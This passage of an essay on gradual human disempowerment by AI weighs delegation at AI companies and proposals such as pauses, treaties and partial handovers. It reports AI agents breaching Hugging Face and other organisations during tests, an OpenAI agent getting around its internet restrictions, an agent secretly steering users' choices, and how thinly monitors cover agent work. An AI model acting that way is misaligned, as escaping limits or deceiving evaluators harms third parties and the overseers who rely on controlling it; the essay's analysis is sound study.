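Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to other AI systems. An early case was Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Chatbots from unrelated companies now reproduce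 the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems can reproduce it easily.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. South Korea and Taiwan had authoritarian governments that invested in schooling for their own purposes, and Kulveit and colleagues say the schooling helped turn both into democracies within about two generations. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI systems in its police and ministries might resemble these oil states. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil.

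Kulveit and colleagues think that problems in the economy, the state or culture could spread to the others as easily as a healthy one could correct them, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and opinions. Remedies can also shift the problem from one to another. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. If the state polices culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more power over the state exposes it to any influence AI has had on culture.

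*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face independent AI systems. If the winning teams express values that their human members would not hold on their own, important work could drift away from human values even while people are still doing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over weapons might go unnoticed until humans have already ceded authority. It also calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, without which nobody can reliably detect it.

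### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly fight back and that every feedback makes the trend worse. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, activists have gone on hunger strike, and the professionals now at risk may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ, and doubts that disempowerment would be as global and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. He adds that some of the most serious upheavals may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, and not only from the technology itself.

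Jedlička is right that a story about passive people needs a reason for their passivity. Kulveit and colleagues give one: they expect AI companies to use their wealth to shape law and opinion, and AI-equipped police to stop revolts early. But this assumes that the companies and the police would already be much more powerful than the public before most people became angry. The historical cases help Jedlička less than he suggests, because the machine-breakers lost. Resistance might make the handover violent without making it deliberate.

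Differences between countries would protect human control only if the more cautious countries could safely move slowly, which is Assadi's condition of a strong defensive advantage. Without that advantage, competition would favor the less cautious countries.

### How far companies have delegated

The companies that build AI are the furthest along. A 2026 report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes between doing AI research, reviewing it and making the decisions (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

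AI systems now do most of the routine work of AI development. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. It also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved its work. At OpenAI, AI agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a human researcher works.

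People review very little of this directly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read at most about one in a million.

Humans still make most of the major decisions, such as which research to pursue, when to start a large training run and what to release. But in one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the overall direction. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating these decisions too, and interpret the companies' forecasts to mean that humans could be out of the process entirely in 2027 or 2028.

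They expect this because people become the slowest part of the work once AI has sped up everything else. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, and a company reserves ten of them for its staff. If AI systems do the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 11 days. Halving the human part would then save 46% of the time, compared with 5% before the speedup. The more a company has automated, the more it gains by automating the rest. Anthropic says that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is already spent waiting for people.

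Most of these figures come from the companies, which each choose their own measures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they led. The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of how much that code matters. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the public cannot settle the matter from the most extensive outside assessment so far, by the testing organisation METR, because the published version omits most of the decisive evidence. METR also planned to check how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped midway through the assessment. Companies might overstate automation to impress investors or understate it to reassure regulators.

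Ordinary firms are far behind in delegating work to AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. If delegating already gave ordinary firms a large advantage, more of them would probably be using AI by now. The growth advantage in the selection example may therefore be small or absent in most industries today, even if it is already large in AI research.

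### Restraint in 2026

If competition leaves companies no choice, we would expect them to rarely hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore allows a pause mainly when Anthropic could stop with little risk of losing its lead.

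In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

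Calls for a slowdown then became more general. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic could adopt only the evaluators on its own, and it promised to do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and made the same promise, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

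Eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company then suspended the rest of its training on its most capable models and any use of them that involved outside tools. It also shelved a new model it had planned to release in October.

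These pauses show that AI companies can stop, sometimes with real sacrifice. But each followed trouble with the company's own systems, and none required a rival to stop. In late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Progress has not visibly slowed since. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed. Anthropic has said it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. We don't know how fast the companies would have gone without the pauses, but so far they seem to be racing with interruptions rather than moving at a pace they chose together.

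### Taking decisions back

People can dismiss an AI system more easily than a government, and OpenAI's pauses show that it can switch off agents it relies on heavily. Delegation is not a handover if people can take back every decision they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports part of this objection. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to recover it, so automation alone does not qualify.

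But people can keep formal authority after they lose the means to use it. An AI company can suspend research for a month and lose only time. A country whose AI systems run its hospitals, power grid and food distribution could not switch them off for a month unless it had kept enough trained people to take over, and nobody pays for spare staff indefinitely when rivals do not. Even in research, OpenAI would need almost six new researchers for each one it employs to replace its agents hour for hour, although hours are a crude measure of output.

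People must also notice when they should intervene. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve them by habit, keeping authority in name only. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly instructed to favour.

Each delegated decision might therefore be reversible on its own even if all of them together are not. A company that took its decisions back alone would lose ground to its rivals, so taking them back would require the same coordination that was missing when it delegated them.

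### Owners and laws

Another reply is that humans will still own the companies, so the AI systems will work for people as employees do. Shareholders could collect the profits and replace AI managers they disliked. Ownership might keep many people comfortable, but the owners compete too. In the selection example, an investor who insists on human managers earns less each year than one who doesn't, and after 46 years holds a much smaller share of the world's wealth. People who own nothing would depend on the state or on the owners' generosity.

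Law is a stronger safeguard, because it can bind all competitors at once. If every company in a country must have a human board that takes the major decisions, obeying puts none of them at a disadvantage to a domestic rival. Such a law is weaker when business can move elsewhere. Delaware's draft law for companies without human directors shows how one jurisdiction might attract firms by permitting what others forbid. A human board could also sign whatever its AI advisers proposed, like the committee in *AI 2027*. The law would have to ensure that board members use their own judgement, which is much harder to check than whether they signed.

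### Handing over as parents do

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans can keep control in the long run, because selection will favour those who let AI systems make the critical decisions. On this view, the real question is probably what kind of handover takes place. The best kind could even look like gradual disempowerment, with morally serious AI systems replacing short-sighted profit-seekers.

The blogger's comparison with older people passing society on to younger ones shows that a gradual transfer of power can be legitimate, even to successors with different values. But parents raise their children for many years before the children take over, and the children have roughly their parents' abilities. Each generation also dies, so one that governs badly can do great damage but is eventually replaced. AI systems could be far more capable than the people who made them and could hold power indefinitely.

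Passing the world to one's children also satisfies Assadi's test, because almost everyone would choose it beforehand. A gradual handover to AI would satisfy it only if people wanted it before competition made it hard to refuse or growing up with AI changed what they wanted.

Children do not inherit the world by outcompeting their parents for customers or territory. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wants successors that revise their values when they hear a better argument, but competition rewards systems for winning contracts and wars, whether or not they do this. The blogger suggests that, by the time AI systems run much of the economy, regulators should require them to be virtuous. Regulators could enforce this only if they were able to reject a profitable system that failed the test, and if other countries did not then admit it.

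## Proposals for keeping the choice open and the risks each brings

To prevent an unplanned handover, somebody has to restrain every company and government that might gain by delegating to AI. Two of Assadi's three conditions for this, a world government and strong coordination between rivals, require institutions that can make everyone obey. Such an institution might never lift its restrictions, or a ruler might take it over and use its inspectors and records for his own ends. Keeping it weak to avoid these dangers would let the competition to delegate return.

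### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose the longest wait. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving whatever it has found worthwhile. Ord wants people to be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, though they need not have settled every question in ethics. A handover to AI would also be a step of this kind.

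*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill described the idea in more detail. He imagined perhaps ten billion people, far better informed than we are, spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable while they leave other stars unsettled. They would commit in advance only to things that help on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world and more empathy. AI systems would do moral philosophy and present arguments for people to judge. MacAskill thought the reflection could end with humans gradually passing decisions to AI over a very long time, but he considered it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and do it.

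Proposed waits range from centuries to a million years. In the model of waiting with its original inputs, waiting is worthwhile only if the option to decide later has at least about a 42% chance of surviving. That allows a 0.29% annual risk of losing the option over 300 years, but less than 0.009% over 10,000 years. For a wait that long, extinction would have to be very unlikely, and tyranny, permanent taboos and competition almost as unlikely.

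In 2021 Robin Hanson attacked the idea on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that people's many small choices are correlated and add up, within a few decades, to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. Such changes are common, and to prevent them for centuries, governments would need much stronger and more intrusive coordination than they need to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thought such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

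Hanson also expected the wait to change people. They would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the reflection might continue forever. He did allow that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions.

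Defenders reply that a reflection need not stop every harmful change. Governments could forbid only the few irreversible steps and protect honest inquiry in the meantime. Ord proposes something similar. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warns that a single world state might become totalitarian or lock in bad values. Other defenders point out that most past societies changed very slowly, so people could probably live contentedly in a slow one. That makes a reflection look easier to sustain, but it also supports Hanson's fear that nobody would want to end it. Some defenders accept that this could happen but would still prefer an endless reflection to a future in which competition had destroyed most of what people value, while Hanson has the opposite preference.

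The narrow version avoids most of Hanson's objection because governments would forbid only a handful of irreversible steps, and ordinary competition would go on. The drawback is that companies could still delegate one decision after another to AI, because each delegation would be reversible on its own.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could even start such a reflection. To end the danger of nuclear war, people might have to create a global government or let one power monopolise nuclear weapons, and either is the kind of decision the reflection is meant to examine. So is enhancing people's intelligence so that they reflect better, or extending their lives so that those who start will see the end. Stocker also thinks a reflection would be unstable and that only authoritarian institutions could hold it together. Some 500 generations would have to give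 up gains for the sake of people they would never meet. A group that expected a large reward for being first to explore the galaxy would have a selfish reason to break the agreement, and since everyone would know this, nobody would expect the reflection to finish.

Stocker considers whether machines could finish the reflection in days. By common estimates, all human thought so far has taken about 10^36 computations, and a planet-sized computer might perform 10^42 a second. He replies that people would still have to get as far as building such a machine without making an irreversible mistake. Using the machine to decide on AI succession raises a further problem, because to trust its conclusions, people would need to know that it reasons well about ethics, which is much of what they need to know about a successor.

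Stocker also suspects that there is no single answer to find, since good values may be incompatible with one another. This matters less for succession than for his larger question, because people can recognise that some successors would be terrible without agreeing on the best possible society. His argument about selfish defection is also too strong, because it assumes a large prize for whoever moves first and no effective penalty. Governments have kept their territorial claims in Antarctica frozen since 1961, though the prize there has been small. His point about the order of events is much harder to answer, because the institutions people build to gain time will influence who decides at the end of it.

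### Three kinds of pause

A pause before superintelligence would be far shorter than a long reflection. Bostrom compares three ways to pause, and the pauses would end for different reasons.

The developer with the best system could use its lead to delay launch while it tests and adjusts the system. This needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be brief. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Bostrom thinks the leading developers are closer together than that suggests. He still expects a few months at this stage to be more useful than the same time earlier, because researchers could study the actual system. One of his models assumes that they make very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, continue quickly for about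 a year, and then slow down. A few months might be enough to discover that a system was scheming, but probably not to work out whether digital minds are conscious.

A government could instead impose a moratorium on its own developers. Bostrom thinks a moratorium won by a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence is more likely to last than one that officials adopt for technical reasons, which they could lift on the same grounds. He also warns against exempting national security, because work would then move into the military, with less democratic oversight, and a small group might find it easier to use AI to seize power. Rather than ban development outright, governments could let developers proceed once their systems met a safety standard, but Bostrom doubts that a precise enough standard would be easy to write.

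An international prohibition would be the hardest to end, since tight enforcement would stop development everywhere. Bostrom adds that the enforcement regime might become a global totalitarian system. With looser enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative countries. He sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

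A pause that binds more actors holds back competition better but is harder to end. Bostrom would have developers move quickly towards advanced AI and then take the short pause that his models favour. That would suit someone who worries mainly about people dying while they wait for advanced AI, but it would do little for someone who wants several generations to consider who should rule.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

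*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for the strictest kind of pause. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers had already used four or five times the proposed limit to train some models available in 2025. People could keep using existing AI, but inspectors would locate the world's AI chips and allow no cluster larger than 16 leading chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings.

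The plan also bans research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes a hundred times the legal limit to train today could be trained within the limit in a little over four years. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but see no other way to make a long halt work. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

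These research limits could make the halt hard to lift. The suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment research field with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But researchers would have to build that record on systems no more capable than the treaty allows, without the rapid learning that Bostrom expects once they can study the more advanced systems directly. A cautious government could always object that evidence from the permitted systems might not apply to more capable ones.

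The draft treaty has no expiry date, and a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. But only the United States and China would initially sit on its governing council, because Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties. If each country had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to lift the ban, both would agree 64% of the time, compared with 11% for ten powers with vetoes. A two-member council would be less legitimate, since two governments would decide for everyone else, but each new member with a veto would lower the chance of lifting the ban.

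Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will for the treaty yet, so they propose building the treaty up in stages. Governments would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add more burdensome restrictions as support grew. Arms control has usually developed this way, and it lets governments learn whether inspection works before they depend on it. Governments would also need stages for relaxing the restrictions. Finke observes that people who design AI treaties have paid little attention to how the treaties should end.

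Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a government could abuse the powers the treaty creates, such as centralised control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They answer that the present course is far more dangerous, because a private company might build an obedient superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit abuse, they suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. The comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners, but less so for the fortieth year of a halt, when a government seeking what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity would have a register of every large computer and every expert.

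Delay also makes the plan harder to carry out. The plan calls for governments to act before anyone trains a system that can substantially automate AI research, because once such a system exists, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude already leads suggest that such a system may be near.

### Closing the gates

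Aguirre proposes a narrower ban, covering only AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would let companies build "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but lacks at least one of those properties, to speed up medicine, science and education.

Governments would first require developers to measure and report the computation they use. Security features in the chips would then help enforce the proposed caps on training and running AI. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems could earn protection from it. Developers would also have to give strong guarantees that the most dangerous systems would be safe and controllable before building them. Governments can loosen liability and licensing rules gradually as evidence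 improves, but stigma rarely eases that way.

Companies that can profit from Tool AI have less reason to break the rules than companies under a general ban. Whether that would be enough depends on what people expect from the AI that is still forbidden. Aguirre argues that rivals are mistaken to race, because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. Governments that agreed with him would keep the gates closed out of self-interest. MacAskill thinks that whoever controls superintelligence may control the world, and governments that shared this view would suspect one another of cheating. Keeping the gates closed would then require inspectors much like those in the MIRI draft.

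Aguirre says humanity as a whole should make any later decision to build more sovereign systems. A worldwide vote, a conference that decides by majority and a requirement of unanimous consent could each arguably satisfy this, but unanimity would make it very hard to allow such systems later. Unanimity is also close to the default in international law. Finke notes that when a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, the parties can generally end it only if all consent.

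### Laws and treaties that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. He thinks this is especially sensible where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems. The period could instead end once computers have done a certain amount of work, because AI could fit many years of thinking and change into one calendar year.

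Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that a government always about to lapse would encourage factions and unsettle property. A more recent success with temporary arrangements is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Other countries joined more readily because the first, American-led arrangement was temporary.

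A ban with an expiry date, or sunset clause, ends unless its supporters win the votes to renew it. This helps if the ban would otherwise last through neglect or because a minority blocks repeal, but not if most voters are frightened or indifferent and renew it every time, as Congress has done with its restriction on heritable genetic changes to embryos.

Sunset clauses have failed both by letting agreements become permanent and by letting them lapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal after 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed only one extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Most people are glad that the first treaty became permanent and many regret that the second lapsed, but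 neither outcome depended on anyone showing that the danger had passed.

More frequent votes would let legislators correct a wrongly renewed restriction sooner, but would also give them more chances to drop one they should have kept. Suppose that each vote carries a 10% chance of wrongly dropping a restriction. Over 60 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 27% if they vote every 20 years and 72% if they vote every five.

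Another weakness, according to Finke, is that AI companies expecting a limit to lapse on a set date could prepare for a sudden burst of development, and everyone with an interest in the result would know exactly when to lobby. A date is also easy to verify but doesn't indicate whether the risk has fallen. Evidence of progress on safety would be more informative but harder to verify. None of the eight treaties Finke surveyed has criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

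Finke's own proposal is a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence on rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and dangerous social upheaval, all three of which must be covered, would justify relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre. A deadlock under this design could lead back to competition, whereas under the MIRI draft it could lead to a permanent ban.

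Expiry dates also work only if somebody honours them. A ruler who controls the legislature can renew any measure that is due to expire, or ignore the expiry date.

### Keeping power divided

MacAskill therefore also wants to prevent autocracy directly. He would have democracies train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, limit access to those systems even for senior executives, and give several branches of government oversight of military AI. Widely available AI advisers could help citizens defend their rights, and communication tools that are hard to censor could help people living under dictators. Such tools would also protect the open argument people need to reflect on succession.

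Some of MacAskill's other suggestions might intensify the race that could force a handover. To stop dictatorships from dominating the world, he suggests that democracies could speed up their own AI development or deny their rivals chips. A wide lead would let one country slow down safely, but it might also tempt that country to rule everyone else. He warns that even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour. He prefers a lead that several democracies share, or a project that includes many countries, with real checks on whoever runs it.

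MacAskill thinks rival governments that distrust each other might still cooperate, because neither would welcome an economy that doubled every six months. If each could detect the other speeding up, they could keep matching each other's restraint, for example by both promising to build only a certain number of power stations a year. He also suggests that the leading country offer to share the gains, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is worth more to it than an 80% chance of the whole prize.

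MacAskill would extend this restraint to space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company or country that seized even part of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Governments could agree to delay such claims, or to start restricting them once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks this requirement could be added now with little resistance, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon. For the same reason, though, governments might abandon it as soon as it went against their interests.

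### Partial handovers

People could also keep the choice open by handing over power gradually. Besides trials in low-stakes work, Bentham's Bulldog suggests other ways to test whether AI systems meet the conditions for a handover. Researchers could watch whether a system stays friendly when it has a real chance to misbehave, or examine its inner workings to learn what motivates it. Professional philosophers could judge whether it reasons better than the best of them. People would then make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI for a time, and hand over more power only as their confidence grew.

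The philosophical test is the weakest. The blogger wants systems that sometimes hold moral views people do not share, so disagreeing with human judges cannot count as failing it. Yet in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Philosophers might be harder to mislead than the volunteers in those experiments, but nobody has shown this.

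To prevent a company from training a successor to serve the company's own interests, the blogger suggests that governments act only on plans that the leading models from several companies all support, while investigators check for collusion. If three models each had an independent 10% chance of supporting a disastrous plan, all three would support it 0.1% of the time. If they shared a flaw that led to this mistake, perhaps because they had learned from the same text, the figure could be close to 10%. The blogger adds that any early handover should include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take power back, though this would work only if the AI systems obeyed it.

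Bentham's Bulldog's other safeguard is to leave humans the solar system and give AI systems most of the rest of the universe. Most people care chiefly about what happens on and near the Earth, so they would lose little that they want, and the AI systems could do a great deal of good elsewhere. But many people would object to torture on a distant planet, and some would object to a galaxy full of lives barely worth living, even if moral theory recommended it.

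The model of waiting can show what the bargain depends on. Suppose that people value their own part at 20, the same as permanent human control, and that its value simply adds to that of the AI part. With the original inputs, a good successor then yields 120. A bad successor yields 20 if it respects the border and 0 if it does not. If r is the chance that a bad successor respects the border,

dividing now = 0.3·120 + 0.7·20·r = 36 + 14·r

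This is always better than a complete handover, which is worth 30, and it is better than even perfectly safe waiting, worth 44, if r is above about 0.57. But a bad successor that passed all the tests might well have deceived its examiners, and the AI systems would control vastly more resources than the humans they had promised to leave alone.

Dividing distant resources now may also be unnecessary. Bentham's Bulldog notes that they would take a very long time to reach, which is one reason people might give them up easily. It is also a reason to decide later. Waiting would be safe only if nobody else could claim the resources in the meantime, so the rules for space that MacAskill proposes would have to be working first.

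### How the proposals affect each threat

| Proposal | Permanent taboos or bans | Changed values | Lasting tyranny | Lost capacity | Forced handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Harms | Helps | Harms | Helps | Helps |
| Leader spends its lead | Nothing | Nothing | Harms | Nothing | Helps briefly |
| National moratorium | Harms | Nothing | Harms | Harms | Helps briefly |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Harms | Nothing | Helps and harms | Harms | Helps |
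| Aguirre's gates | Harms | Nothing | Helps and harms | Nothing | Helps |
| Expiry dates | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Nothing | Harms |
| Limits on autocracy | Nothing | Helps | Helps | Nothing | Helps and harms |
| Rules for space | Nothing | Nothing | Helps | Nothing | Helps |
| Partial handover | Helps | Harms | Helps and harms | Helps | Helps and harms |

Moratoria endanger technical capacity because researchers leave a field where they cannot work. Tool AI would keep chip factories and most engineers busy, and a long reflection would include protection against collapse. Low-stakes trials would give people practice in judging AI systems and supply working examples that could keep a taboo against AI from becoming entrenched. The trials might also lead people to defer to AI before it deserved their trust. None of the pauses would remove the persuasive chatbots that people already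 use, so pausing would do little to keep people's values from drifting.

Each proposal's risk of tyranny depends on who holds the new powers. The MIRI treaty and Aguirre's gates would stop a small group from using superintelligence to take over, but both would give officials control of the chips that everyone's AI runs on. Expiry dates help only while leaders still obey the law. A lead in AI is dangerous if it is large enough to let its holder dominate others, but such a lead would also allow the longest pause. Governments that handed over only some of their work, to AI from several competing companies, would be harder for any one company to capture. Votes and property granted gradually to digital minds might become impossible to withdraw, even if the trials went badly.

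Adding an expiry date to the MIRI treaty would make a permanent ban less likely but a return to competition more likely. Some measures against autocracy avoid this tradeoff. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and using multiple suppliers. Both measures would be useful during a pause, a race or a trial handover, and neither requires governments to decide first how long humanity should wait.
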